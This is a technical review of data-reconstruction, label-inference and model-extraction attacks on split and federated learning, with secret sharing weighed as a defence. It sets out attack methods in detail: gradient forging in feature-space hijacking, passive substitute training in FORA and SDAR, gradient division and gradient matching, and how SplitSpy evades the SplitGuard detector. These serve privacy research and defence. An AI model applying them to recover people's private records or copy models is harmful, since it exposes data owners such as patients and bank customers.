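# Model stealing and data inference from the outputs of machine-learning clients, and whether secret sharing can block them

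## What do clients send, who might attack it, and what does secret sharing hide?

Split learning and federated learning train a machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. These owners, called clients, may be hospitals with patient scans, a bank and a shop with records on the same customers, or a few million phones. Clients send out numbers computed from their raw data, usually to a server that coordinates the training. Researchers have used these numbers to rebuild private inputs, work out labels, and copy parts of a model that its owner meant to keep private. Secret sharing, a cryptographic technique from 1979, might prevent this by dividing each number into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. How much it helps depends on which messages the clients send and who can read them.

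Most of this work concerns neural networks. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers (the weights, or parameters) and then usually applies a simple non-linear function. Training runs an example forward through the layers and compares the result with the correct answer (the label) to get an error score (the loss). A backward pass from the last layer to the first then computes gradients, which measure how much a small change in a given weight or intermediate value would change the loss. Each weight is adjusted slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats.

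### One training step, message by message

Split learning divides a neural network's layers into two parts. *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) describes a version in which the client holds the first layers (the client model) and the server holds the rest (the server model). The client runs its data through its layers and sends the server the outputs of the last one, called activations, along with the labels. The server finishes the forward pass, computes the loss, works backward through its layers and returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The client needs only this gradient from the server to update its own weights.

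The two halves together make the same update as an unsplit network. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, Gupta and Raskar measured 92.43% accuracy with the split and 92.45% on a single machine. Clients also compute much less. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) reports 0.15 trillion operations per client in a test with 100 clients, compared with 29.4 trillion for federated learning. Any added cryptography reduces that saving.

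When there are several clients, they train in turn, and each one first fetches the weights of the client that trained last. Gupta and Raskar encrypt those weights in transit, but every client ends up with the same client model, so the server can get a copy from any one client willing to share it.

Sending the labels is an obvious weakness when they are diagnoses. Vepakomma and colleagues proposed U-shaped split learning for hospitals with this problem. It gives the client the last layers as well as the first, so the client computes the loss and the labels never leave it. This requires a second round trip, which exactly doubles the traffic of a training step, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*. They still consider it necessary for language models. A language model learns to predict the next word, so its labels are the input text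 shifted by one position, and a client that sends its labels has sent its text.

In vertical federated learning, the clients hold different facts about the same people. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, give the example of an insurer that wants to predict risk with the help of a healthcare centre and a maker of wearable devices. The insurer has the labels and is the "active" party; the other two are "passive". The parties first identify their common customers, typically with private set intersection, a protocol that hides every record outside the overlap. Each party still learns which of its customers the others also know, as Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Vertical Federated Learning*. Then, for each batch, the active party sends out customer IDs and the passive parties return activations. The active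 party joins the activations, runs the remaining layers and sends each passive party its own gradient. A separate server can also run the joint layers, as Ye, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability*. Every later prediction needs fresh activations from all parties, so the exposure continues after training.

In ordinary federated learning, each participating client trains the whole network. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), the server sends the current model to a random selection of clients. Each client trains it on local data and sends the result back, and the server averages the results, weighting each client by its number of examples.

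The model a client returns can reveal a lot about its data. Suppose the client takes a single gradient step on all its data. It returns w − ηg, where w is the model it received, η the step size and g its gradient. A server that knows w and η can then calculate g exactly. McMahan and colleagues gave an example in which the model's input is a list of the words a user has typed, and the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words those were. They also observed, correctly, that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, but that limit still allows an update to reveal a great deal.

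| Protocol | Message | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split learning | Activations and labels | Client | Server |
| | Gradient at the cut | Server | Client |
| | Client-model weights, between turns | Client | Next client |
| U-shaped split learning | Activations of the first layers | Client | Server |
| | Activations of the server's layers | Server | Client |
| | Gradient at the second cut | Client | Server |
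| | Gradient at the first cut | Server | Client |
| Vertical federated learning | IDs of the examples in the batch | Active party | Passive parties |
| | Activations | Passive party | Active party |
| | Gradient for that party's activations | Active party | Passive party |
| Federated learning | Current model | Server | Clients |
| | Locally trained model, or a gradient | Client | Server |

### Who attacks, and with what

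A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants and what the attacker can see, do and know. Success rates for attacks and proofs for defences hold only under their own threat models, which differ a great deal in this field.

The attacker's position determines which rows of the table the attacker can read. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) explains that whoever controls the server in federated learning can inspect every message sent to it in every round, while a client sees only what the server sends in the rounds that client joins. In vertical learning, the active party already has the labels and would like the others' features, while the passive parties would like the labels. Secret sharing adds the position of share-holder, a machine that keeps pieces of other parties' values and computes on them.

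Attackers also differ in behaviour. An honest-but-curious attacker follows the protocol but tries to learn more from the data it receives. A malicious attacker may send anything, such as a forged gradient that pushes the client model towards activations that are easy to invert. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025) notes that passive attacks are harder to detect, while active ones give the attacker more control. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) finds that protective defences for split learning often assume an honest-but-curious attacker. A proof under that assumption does not cover a server that forges its gradients.

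Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker may know the client model's architecture (how many layers, of what kind) or even its weights. It may be able to query the model, feeding it chosen inputs and seeing the outputs. It may also have auxiliary data that resemble the victim's. Shabbir and colleagues report that a similar distribution is enough for several attacks, so a server attacking a hospital's chest X-rays might be able to use a public collection of other people's X-rays.

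Two early arguments that activations are safe to send look weak given what an attacker needs to know and what it may already know. Gupta and Raskar argued that a server could not discover the client's weights, because a fully connected layer with N outputs has at least N! equivalent orderings, and trying them at one per second for 4,096 outputs would take longer than the age of the universe. But equivalent orderings give functionally identical networks, so an attacker needs to find only one of them. The second argument is a proof, cited by Liu and colleagues in their survey of vertical learning, that nobody can recover a client's features exactly from its messages without prior knowledge of the data. Attackers usually have some prior knowledge, and even an approximate copy of a medical scan is harmful.

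A threat model can also assume that attackers know too much. Zhao and colleagues studied backdoor attacks, in which a passive party plants a hidden trigger that later controls predictions. All the attacks they reviewed assumed knowledge of the task, such as an example of the target class or the full list of classes. The active party doesn't have to disclose any of this, and Zhao and colleagues found that none of the attacks was feasible without it. Label-inference attacks that start from a few labelled examples may be unrealistic for the same reason. But withholding this information doesn't always hide the task, since a wearables maker that signs a contract with an insurer can guess fairly well what the insurer wants to predict.

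The last feature is the attacker's goal. The attacker may try to recover the inputs (data reconstruction) or the labels (label inference), or to build a working copy of a model or recover its weights (model extraction). In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out only whether a particular person's record was in the training set, which is damaging if the set consists of, say, psychiatric patients. Achieving one goal can help with another. For example, a split-learning server that has built a good imitation of the client model can use it to train a second network that turns activations back into inputs. In ordinary federated learning, a client doesn't need to extract the model because the server sends it the whole model.

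### Secret sharing in small numbers

Suppose a client wants two servers, A and B, to hold the number 23 without either of them knowing it. All arithmetic is modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The client draws a random number from 0 to 96, say 58, and gives it to A. It then computes 23 − 58 = −35, which is 62 modulo 97, and gives 62 to B. Adding the two shares gives 120, which is 23 modulo 97.

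A learns nothing about the secret from its share, because the client drew that share without looking at the secret. B's share does depend on the secret, but for any secret s and any value v from 0 to 96, exactly one random draw gives B the share v, namely s − v modulo 97. All 97 draws are equally likely, so B sees each value with probability 1/97 whatever the secret is. For example, if B holds 62, the secret is 23 if A holds 58 and 80 if A holds 18, and B's share gives it no reason to prefer either. More computing power would not help. Taking the remainder is essential, because with ordinary subtraction B would hold −35 in the first case and could conclude that the secret lies between −35 and 61.

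(Activations are fractions, of course. In practice one scales them up to whole numbers and uses a modulus far larger than 97.)

Adding two shared values takes no communication. If the second value is 40, with shares 90 for A and 47 for B, A adds its two shares and gets 148, which is 51 modulo 97. B gets 109, which is 12. The new shares sum to 63, which is 23 + 40. Multiplying by a public number also takes no communication, because each server multiplies its own share. A layer with public weights, up to its non-linear function, therefore takes almost no extra work.

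Multiplying two secrets is another matter. The product (58 + 62) × (90 + 47) contains the terms 58 × 47 and 62 × 90, and each of these mixes a number that only A has with a number that only B has. The usual way round this is a trick of the cryptographer Donald Beaver's, which Orlandi (2018) sets out in a lecture. Beforehand, the servers obtain shares of three numbers that neither of them knows: a and b, both random, and c = ab. To multiply x by y they reveal two masked values to each other, e = x + a and d = y + b. The product is then

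xy = c + e·y + d·x − e·d,

as one can check by multiplying out. Since e and d are now public, each server can compute its share of the right-hand side alone, with only one of them subtracting e·d.

If x = 23, y = 40, a = 11 and b = 70, then c = 91 and the revealed values are e = 34 and d = 13. If the servers' shares of c are 50 and 41, A ends up with 27 and B with 20. These add up to 47, which is the remainder when 23 × 40 = 920 is divided by 97. Revealing 34 is harmless because a is random and hides x just as a share would, but only if a is used once. If the servers used the same a for a second secret, the difference between the two revealed values would be the difference between the two secrets.

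So every multiplication of secrets uses up a fresh triple and requires an exchange of messages. Producing the triples is slow and typically needs public-key cryptography; according to Orlandi, the later phase, which uses them, is about ten times faster. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications per example if the weights are secret too. The non-linear functions between layers often require comparisons, which are neither sums nor products and need their own protocols. High overhead still limits the use of such protocols in real applications, especially where they must withstand malicious parties; De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason for comparing protocols experimentally.

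Another drawback of additive sharing is that the value is lost if one server loses its share. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a scheme that can tolerate lost shares. The client picks a random polynomial whose value at zero is the secret and gives each holder its value at a different nonzero point. For example, to share the secret 23 among three holders, the client can use the line q(x) = 23 + 15x and hand out q(1) = 38, q(2) = 53 and q(3) = 68. Any two holders can work out the line and its value at zero; the first two compute 2 × 38 − 53 = 23. A single holder has only one point, and exactly one line passes through it for each possible secret, so one share does not determine the secret.

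In general, a polynomial of degree T lets any T + 1 holders restore the secret, while any T holders who pool their shares learn nothing about it. T is the collusion threshold. With three holders and T = 1, the secret can still be restored if one holder drops out, and no single holder can learn it alone. Raising T protects against larger groups of colluding holders but allows fewer dropouts. The scheme assumes that no more than T holders collude, which cannot be checked mathematically. If one company runs two of the three machines, it can restore the secret despite a threshold of 1.

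Addition works on Shamir's shares as before, with each holder adding its own. Multiplication again takes more work. If the three holders also have shares of 40 from the line 40 + 2x (42, 44 and 46) and each multiplies its two shares, the results lie on a curve of degree 2, so recovering 47 takes all three, where two were enough before. This method therefore needs at least 2T + 1 holders, plus an extra round of messages to bring the degree back down.

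Neither scheme by itself protects against a holder who reports a false share. If the second holder reports 54 when its share is 53, the first two holders recover 22, with no sign in the arithmetic that the result is wrong.

### What the guarantee covers

A secure protocol for computing on shares reveals only its agreed output and what the parties can infer by combining that output with what they already knew. Cryptographers define this guarantee by comparison with an imaginary trusted person who collects all the inputs, does the calculation and hands out only the results. The protocol is secure if the attackers could use their own inputs and the results that person would have given them to produce everything they see while it runs. The guarantee requires that no more than T parties collude and that the attackers behave as the proof assumes. It doesn't ensure that the inputs are sensible,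 so a forged gradient goes into the calculation like any other number.

Other tools give similar guarantees by different methods. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted values, function secret sharing hides a function from the two servers that evaluate it, Lagrange coding extends Shamir's polynomials to many values and many workers, and secure aggregation lets a federated server see only the sum of its clients' updates. Judging any of these tools requires knowing what the agreed output is.

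In machine learning, several things could count as the output. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of vertical learning, rank protocols by how much they expose. The basic kind sends activations and gradients in the clear. The next encrypts those messages but lets each party see the gradient for its own weights, summed over a batch of examples. A stronger kind hides everything except the finished models. The strictest hides the models too and releases only predictions, which the survey describes as hard to scale. One could prove any of the last three secure with respect to its own output. Yet the survey lists label-inference attacks against every level except the strictest, and even there somebody receives the predictions as output.

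Even a secure protocol can reveal a private input through its output. Suppose two hospitals use one to add 23 and 40, and both receive the total, 63. The hospital that supplied the 40 can subtract it to get the other's 23. This doesn't violate the protocol's security guarantee, which doesn't cover what a party can work out from the output and its own input. It is much harder to work out how much a sum of thousands of updates, a trained model or a series of predictions reveals, and a proof that the protocol is secure doesn't answer that question.

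## How can a client's inputs be rebuilt from its activations?

The first layers of an image network change a picture without losing much of its information. Suppose a client model receives two pixels, of brightness 0.2 and 0.7, and sends their sum, 0.9, and the second minus the first, 0.5. A server with access to these formulas can add the two outputs and halve the result to get 0.7, then subtract that from 0.9 to get 0.2. Real layers often follow such sums with a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. If the layer had computed the first pixel minus the second, the ReLU would have turned −0.5 into 0. The server could then work out only that the pixels sum to 0.9 and that the first is no brighter than the second. It would have to fill in the rest using general facts about pictures, such as the fact that neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

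Activations also contain plenty of numbers to work from. A 32 × 32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which the client's part of a standard image network turns such an image into 4,096 numbers. The main difficulty is that whoever runs the server doesn't know which calculation produced them.

### When the server knows the client model

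Sometimes the server does know. Many model owners deploy networks that anyone can download, and in ordinary split learning any client could pass on the shared client model. He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, studied such a server after training, when clients send activations only to get predictions. Write f for the client model and x for the private image. The server receives f(x) and searches for an image x′ that minimises

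‖f(x′) − f(x)‖² + λ·TV(x′).

The first term is the squared distance between the guess's activations and those the client sent. The second, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It favours smooth images, and λ sets how much it counts. The server starts from a plain grey picture and adjusts the pixels to lower the total, 500 times for shallow splits and 5,000 for deep ones. This is like ordinary training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

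This section repeatedly uses two measures of how closely a rebuilt image matches the original. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between their pixels, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1 unless stated otherwise. Some papers report it on a logarithmic scale called PSNR, so their errors below are approximate conversions. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images.

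He and colleagues attacked a network with six convolutional layers, in which each output depends only on a small patch of the layer before, using CIFAR-10 photographs. When the network was split after the first layer, the rebuilt images were practically copies of the originals, with an error of about 0.0002 and an SSIM of 0.996. The error and SSIM were 0.011 and 0.69 with the split after the fourth layer, and 0.046 and 0.16 after the sixth. He and colleagues count any image with an SSIM below 0.3 as unrecognisable.

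A server that doesn't know the weights can do about as well if it can query the client model. It feeds in its own images, records the activations, and trains a decoder network to turn them back into images. Images from the same distribution as the training data worked nearly as well as the training data (an SSIM of 0.68 after four layers, compared with 0.69). Random noise gave only 0.29.

In split training the server can't normally make such queries. He and colleagues also tried an attack without them, in which the server trains its own version of the first layers on similar labelled images until they classify well together with its real later layers. The server then inverts this imitation in place of the client's model. With the right architecture, the rebuilt images had an SSIM of 0.91 after one layer but 0.17 after four. An imitation can classify images correctly while producing quite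 different activations from the client's, in which case inverting it is of little use. The later attacks are largely attempts to make the imitation's activations match the client's.

### Training the client to be readable

*Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) describes the feature-space hijacking attack, in which a malicious server trains the client's model to imitate a network that the server already knows how to invert. The server can do this because the client updates its model with whatever gradient the server returns. It can then rebuild the client's inputs from its activations.

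The server needs unlabelled auxiliary images of the same general kind as the client's. It does not need to know the client's architecture or the task. It trains three networks of its own: an encoder E, whose outputs (codes) have the same size as the client's activations, a decoder R, which turns codes back into images, and a discriminator D, which outputs a number between 0 and 1. With a standing for an auxiliary image, each training step has three parts:

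1. The server adjusts E and R to minimise ‖R(E(a)) − a‖², so that R learns to undo E.
2. It adjusts D to minimise log(1 − D(E(a))) + log D(f(x)). This pushes D towards 1 on the server's own codes and towards 0 on the client's activations.
3. It computes log(1 − D(f(x))) and sends the client the gradient of this quantity in place of the gradient for the real task. By following it, the client changes f so that D mistakes its activations for the server's codes.

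After enough steps, the server computes R(f(x)) to reconstruct x. In their experiments, Pasquini and colleagues used a variant of the second and third losses that makes this kind of adversarial training more stable. U-shaped split learning does not protect the client, because the server can feed arbitrary numbers to the client's last layers, ignore the gradient that comes back, and send its forged gradient to the first layers as before.

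The attack isn't guaranteed to reconstruct the right image, because the server doesn't have the client's input x and so can't compare f(x) with E(x). The losses only make the distribution of the client's activations resemble that of the server's codes. In principle, the client model could encode a dark-haired face the way E encodes a blond one, and D would then reconstruct the face with blond hair. Experiments show that this mostly doesn't happen. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024), which introduced a later attack called FORA, reports noticeable colour shifts in some hijacked reconstructions, and a mismatch of this kind might be the cause.

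The experiments are still fairly convincing. Pasquini and colleagues accurately rebuilt digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) within about 1,000 training steps, handwritten characters from 1,623 classes (Omniglot) within about 2,000, and celebrity faces (CelebA) within about 3,000. They show the errors only in plots. In *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose*, Fu, Ma and colleagues (2023) repeated the attack with the same settings and reported an SSIM of 0.70 and an error of 0.172 on CIFAR-10. If they scaled pixels from −1 to 1, as Pasquini and colleagues did, this is an error of 0.043 on the 0-to-1 scale. On ImageNet, which has more varied photographs, the SSIM was 0.45.

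The auxiliary images can differ a lot from the private ones. Pasquini and colleagues attacked CelebA using UTKFace, which has a much wider range of ages and ethnicities, and found almost no loss of quality. When they swapped the two datasets, the server rebuilt pictures of infants and grey-scale pictures, although CelebA has neither. When they removed all examples of one digit from the server's auxiliary data, the error on that digit rose only slightly, except when the digit was zero.

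A server can infer a single fact about each picture by using a classifier instead of the decoder. One such classifier inferred the sex of the person shown with more than 90% accuracy, in fewer steps than a full reconstruction takes. Because each batch comes from an identified client, the server can also link whatever it recovers to that client.

### Catching a hijacker by its gradients

A hijacking server has to send false gradients, so a client can look for signs of them. In honest training of a classifier, the gradient for an example depends on its label, but a hijacking server's gradients don't, because none of the three losses uses labels.

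SplitGuard, an early detector of hijacking servers, has the client occasionally send examples with deliberately wrong labels. An honest server returns gradients for them that stand out in size and direction, while a hijacker's look the same as usual. Fu and colleagues evaded this check with SplitSpy, a modified attack that trains an honest server model on the side, picks out the examples whose labels are least likely under that model, and returns honest gradients for those alone. SplitGuard then scored the attacker like an honest server. Even without an attack, the server trains on the false labels and loses some accuracy.

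Fu and colleagues' own detector, Gradients Scrutinizer, does not alter the training data. For each batch, the client measures how closely the received gradients point in the same direction, averaged separately over pairs of examples with the same label and pairs with different labels. The two averages differ clearly in honest training but barely differ under hijacking. The detector combines the size of this gap with the overlap between the two groups and how erratically the averages change from step to step. It starts at step 50 and bases its decision on a window of ten steps. On MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet, it flagged the hijacker at step 59, when the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images had an SSIM of 0.09 and showed nothing useful.

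Fu and colleagues also give a proof that a hijacker's gradients have the same average for every label, on the ground that the loss contains no label. This does not follow. The gradients also depend on the activations, and cats and lorries have different activations. The case for the detector therefore rests on the experiments, which include four attempts to evade it:

- mixing in honest gradients with a weight of 80%
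- making the discriminator depend on labels
- switching between honest and forged gradients every ten steps
- giving the labels to the attacker's networks as an extra input

The detector caught all four. It was less reliable with batches of 16 examples than with the usual 64. It also needs class labels, so a task such as predicting a blood-pressure reading would require a different test.

As the honest share of a hijacker's gradients approaches 100%, the server becomes harder to catch but loses its influence over the client. FORA and SDAR, two more recent attacks, give up that influence entirely. The server sends exactly the gradients that the protocol prescribes and runs the rest of the attack on its own machines, so no test of the received gradients can expose it. This honest-but-curious server may also be the more realistic opponent. *A Stealthy Inference Attack on Split Learning with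 a Split-Fuse Defensive Measure* (Dougherty, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) argues that a large cloud provider would not risk its reputation by sabotaging its customers' models. The client must keep such a server from reading the activations at all, and secret sharing is one candidate for doing so.

### FORA: copying the client from its activations

FORA, short for feature-oriented reconstruction attack, uses a similar contest to the hijacking attack but reverses the roles. The client model trains normally, and the server trains a substitute client S to resemble it. The server again needs only unlabelled auxiliary images. It adjusts a discriminator D to minimise log(1 − D(f(x))) + log D(S(a)), which pushes D towards 1 for the real client's activations and 0 for the substitute's. It adjusts S to minimise

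log(1 − D(S(a))) + ‖φ(S(a)) − φ(f(x))‖.

The first term rewards activations that D classifies as the client's. The second, called maximum mean discrepancy, directly compares the statistics of the two sets of activations. The function φ maps the activations into a space where a small distance between the two sets means that their distributions have similar averages, spread and shape. When training ends, the server trains a decoder R on its own images by minimising ‖R(S(a)) − a‖², then applies R to the activations it saved from the client's last training round.

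*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) tests this with auxiliary images from different datasets than the client's. The server had 5,000 pictures from CINIC-10, a dataset related to CIFAR-10, with the overlap removed, and 10,000 faces from FFHQ for CelebA. At the second of four split points, the rebuilt images had an SSIM of 0.83 on CIFAR-10 (an error of about 0.006) and 0.48 on CelebA (about 0.019). Halving the number of auxiliary images barely weakened the attack, and with a fifth as many it still recovered outlines and most details.

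For faces, the source of the server's images mattered more than their number. When the faces came from CelebA itself, the SSIM rose from 0.48 to 0.78, while the equivalent change for CIFAR-10 made almost no difference. The CelebA result seems to conflict with Pasquini and colleagues' finding that a different collection of faces works about as well, but the attacks and datasets differ. A hijacker can also correct a poor match by changing the client, which a passive server cannot do.

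FORA uses neither the labels nor the server model, so keeping labels on the client should not affect it. On CIFAR-10, the activations of FORA's substitute at the second split point had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the client's (1 means they point in the same direction). PCAT, an earlier passive attack that trains a substitute through the server model, reached 0.59.

### SDAR: using the server's half as well

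Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, return to He and colleagues' idea of training an imitation client against the real server model, g. During training, g adapted to the client's activations and so contains information about them. An imitation client, S, that works well with g should therefore resemble the real client, f. Zhu and colleagues first tried this, along with a decoder trained on S. The decoder rebuilt the server's own images well but the client's badly, because S had overfitted (adapted too closely) to the auxiliary data.

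Their remedy, SDAR (simulator decoding with adversarial regularisation), adds two discriminators. Let b be the label of auxiliary image a, and let ℓ be the ordinary classification loss. With g held fixed, the server adjusts S to minimise

ℓ(g(S(a)), b) − λ₁·log D₁(S(a)),

where D₁ learns to distinguish the client's activations from the imitation's. It adjusts the decoder to minimise

‖R(S(a)) − a‖² − λ₂·log D₂(R(f(x))),

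where D₂ learns to distinguish the server's real images from images decoded from the client's activations. The second term in each expression is a mild correction, with λ₁ at 0.02 and λ₂ at 0.00001 in ordinary split learning.

Zhu and colleagues tested SDAR on four image datasets with ResNet-20, a 20-layer network they chose partly because it is hard to invert. On CIFAR-10, SDAR's mean error over five runs was 0.0084 when the client held 9 layers and 0.0212 when it held 15. PCAT's error at the deeper split was 0.0568. UnSplit, which tries to recover the inputs and the client model together, had an error of 0.0663 and produced unrecognisable images, so an error near that level roughly indicates failure. D₁ accounts for most of SDAR's improvement. Without it, the error at the deeper split rose to 0.0579, whereas without D₂ it rose only to 0.0234.

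These results assume more helpful auxiliary data than FORA had, because Zhu and colleagues gave half of each dataset to the client and half to the server. The attack tolerates some loss of that advantage:

- With auxiliary data a twentieth the size of the client's, the error on CIFAR-10 was 0.030.
- With a different architecture for the imitation, it was 0.026.
- With 10 of 100 classes missing from the auxiliary data, the error on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.022 to 0.033.

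SDAR requires the server's images to be labeled and to all belong to classes that the client also has, so the server could not use CIFAR-100 to attack CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues defend this requirement by saying that the parties have to discuss the task anyway before they can choose a network. That is plausible for a cloud service that helps design the model, but less so when the client keeps the task to itself.

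U-shaped split learning withholds the labels of the client's examples, but SDAR still works if the server knows the classes. The server also trains an imitation of the client's last layers, and randomly changes 10 to 40% of its own labels to reduce overfitting. On CIFAR-10, SDAR inferred about 98% of the client's labels and kept the reconstruction error below 0.025 at the deeper split. Zhu and colleagues chose the best of several settings for each dataset and network. A real attacker has no originals to compare the results with and would have to judge them by eye, although this is not very difficult with photographs.

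### Why deeper splits help, and why they guarantee nothing

Each layer works only from the output of the layer before, so later layers cannot restore a detail of the image once it is lost. A deeper split can therefore never give the server more information about the input. It often gives less, because training a network to detect smiles, for example, does nothing to preserve the pattern of the wallpaper. He et al. also found a sharp drop in reconstruction quality at the first fully connected layer, which mixes all parts of the picture and usually has far fewer outputs than inputs. They recommend that the client keep at least one such layer.

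FORA's reconstructions were much less accurate at later split points. On CIFAR-10, their SSIM fell from 0.93 at the first split point to 0.62 at the third and 0.03 at the fourth, where even PCAT did slightly better.

A failed reconstruction may reflect a weak attack rather than safe activations. At the 15-layer split, SDAR's error was 63% lower than PCAT's on the same kind of activations, which PCAT's blurred results would have suggested were fairly safe. Zhu and colleagues then gave the client every convolutional layer of ResNet-20, leaving the server with only 650 parameters, and SDAR's error was still falling when training stopped. At that split, the client sends 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096 numbers per image, still more than the image contains. The client also does nearly all the computation, which defeats the purpose of split learning.

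Depth offers even less protection against hijacking. Pasquini and colleagues tried four splits and found that the deeper ones mainly slowed the attack and had little effect on the final error. This makes sense, since a hijacked client is trained to produce codes from which a decoder can rebuild the picture, rather than for a task that lets it discard detail.

The width of the layers matters too. Zhu and colleagues halved and doubled the number of filters (the pattern detectors in a convolutional layer) and found that wider client models leaked more, because they send more numbers per image. They note that earlier papers often tested wide, shallow client models, which makes the attacks look stronger than they would be on other models. Sending fewer numbers should help, but it doesn't guarantee that the inputs are safe. Cihangiroglu and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a signal can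 be recovered from surprisingly few measurements if it is close to something a generative model (a network that produces realistic images) can produce.

### How the attacks compare

| Attack | Server's behaviour | What the server needs | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion of a known model (He and colleagues) | Honest-but-curious | The client model's weights | 0.011 after 4 convolutional layers, 0.046 after 6 |
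| Decoder trained on queries (He and colleagues) | Follows the protocol but also queries the client model | Queries and similar images | 0.012 after 4 layers, 0.040 after 6 |
| Feature-space hijacking (Pasquini and colleagues) | Malicious | Similar images, without labels | About 0.04, or 0.13 if the client stops at detection (Fu and colleagues) |
| FORA (*A Stealthy Wrongdoer*) | Honest-but-curious | Similar images, without labels | 0.003 at the first split point, 0.006 at the second, 0.09 at the fourth |
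| SDAR (Zhu and colleagues) | Honest-but-curious | Similar images with labels from the client's classes, and the server model | 0.008 after 9 layers, 0.021 after 15 |

The errors in the table can't be used to rank the attacks, because the networks, splits and auxiliary data all differ. For example, hijacking's error is about twice SDAR's at 15 layers, yet when Zhu and colleagues ran both attacks on the same network, the images rebuilt by hijacking looked slightly better. The FORA and SDAR experiments also used only small images, at most 96 × 96 pixels, and *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* names larger models, such as vision transformers, as a gap in the evidence.

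With SDAR, an attack presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, a server can nearly match the results of hijacking at a deep split while following the protocol exactly. A client that checks its gradients can therefore no longer assume that its data are safe. In 2026, Cihangiroglu and colleagues singled out SDAR as a critical threat to split learning. They proposed compressing the activations, in the most extreme setting from 4,096 numbers per image to 128, and reported that this weakens leading reconstruction attacks by a factor of up to seven.

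## What do gradients, model updates and predictions give away?

A client in ordinary federated learning sends the server a gradient for every weight, but no activations. The server can often recover the client's data from these gradients, in the simplest case with one division.

A unit in a network's first layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. A small change in a weight changes the unit's output in proportion to the input it multiplies, while a change in the bias changes the output by the same amount. The gradient for a weight is therefore the unit's error (how strongly the loss responds to the unit's output) times the input, and the gradient for the bias is the error alone. The server can recover each input by dividing its weight gradient by the bias gradient, with no auxiliary data or search. If the bias gradient is 0.2 and the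 two weight gradients are 0.1 and 0.06, the inputs were 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5 and 0.06 ÷ 0.2 = 0.3. In a later layer, the same division gives the outputs of the previous layer. The server can then try to invert those as it would in split learning, and here it already knows the weights because it sent them.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out this calculation for layers with a ReLU, where it works for any unit that the example activates. It also explains why batches make it harder. Suppose the client has a second example, with an error of 0.3 and inputs of 0.1 and 0.9. The gradients now add up to 0.5 for the bias and 0.13 and 0.33 for the weights. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives 0.26 and 0.66, a mixture of 40% of the first example's inputs and 60% of the second's.

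Different units give different mixtures because they respond to different examples, and a unit that only one example activates still gives that example exactly. Diana and colleagues cite attacks that use such patterns to separate batches of up to about 200 examples, with a server that follows the protocol. These attacks need a batch smaller than the number of inputs per example. Images easily have enough inputs, but a bank record with 20 columns would limit the attacker to batches of fewer than 20. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact batch size. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) found that a moderate overestimate generally didn't harm the attack.

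Tables of numbers are also harder to attack than photographs because the attacker can't judge by eye whether a rebuilt bank record is correct. One existing attack gets around this by running 10 to 30 times and treating the values on which the runs agree as correct. This is slow, and agreement between runs is only a rule of thumb. Diana and colleagues' attack can confirm each record it recovers, but it needs a malicious server that alters the model.

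### Searching for data that fit the gradient

When division isn't enough, the server can search for the data. Gradient matching starts from random noise x′, computes the gradient that x′ would have produced, and adjusts x′ to bring this closer to the gradient g that the client sent. It minimises

D(G(x′, y), g) + λ·TV(x′),

where G(x′, y) is the gradient for the guess x′ with label y. D is a measure of distance, such as the squared difference or one minus the cosine similarity, and the second term again favours smooth images. Attackers usually work out the labels first, since it is difficult to search for images and labels together.

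*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed these attacks and tested them in a range of settings. The rebuilt images got worse as batches and images grew. They were also worse when the model was already well trained or a batch contained several examples of the same class, because different examples then produce similar gradients. The paper also proves an upper limit on the error, which grows with the square root of the batch size and the image size. But the proof assumes that the matching loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, which isn't generally true for neural networks, so the experiments are better evidence. *ARES* (2026) puts the usual limit for such attacks at batches of fewer than 64.

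Guo and colleagues considered gradient matching the most practical kind of attack, because it needs only what the protocol provides, but they found its results unsatisfactory. Attacks that search through the outputs of a pre-trained image generator produce sharper pictures, but these may only show the same kind of thing as the original rather than reproduce it. Guo and colleagues also concluded that ordinary federated learning resists gradient matching even without added defences, because each client takes several training steps before sending an update.

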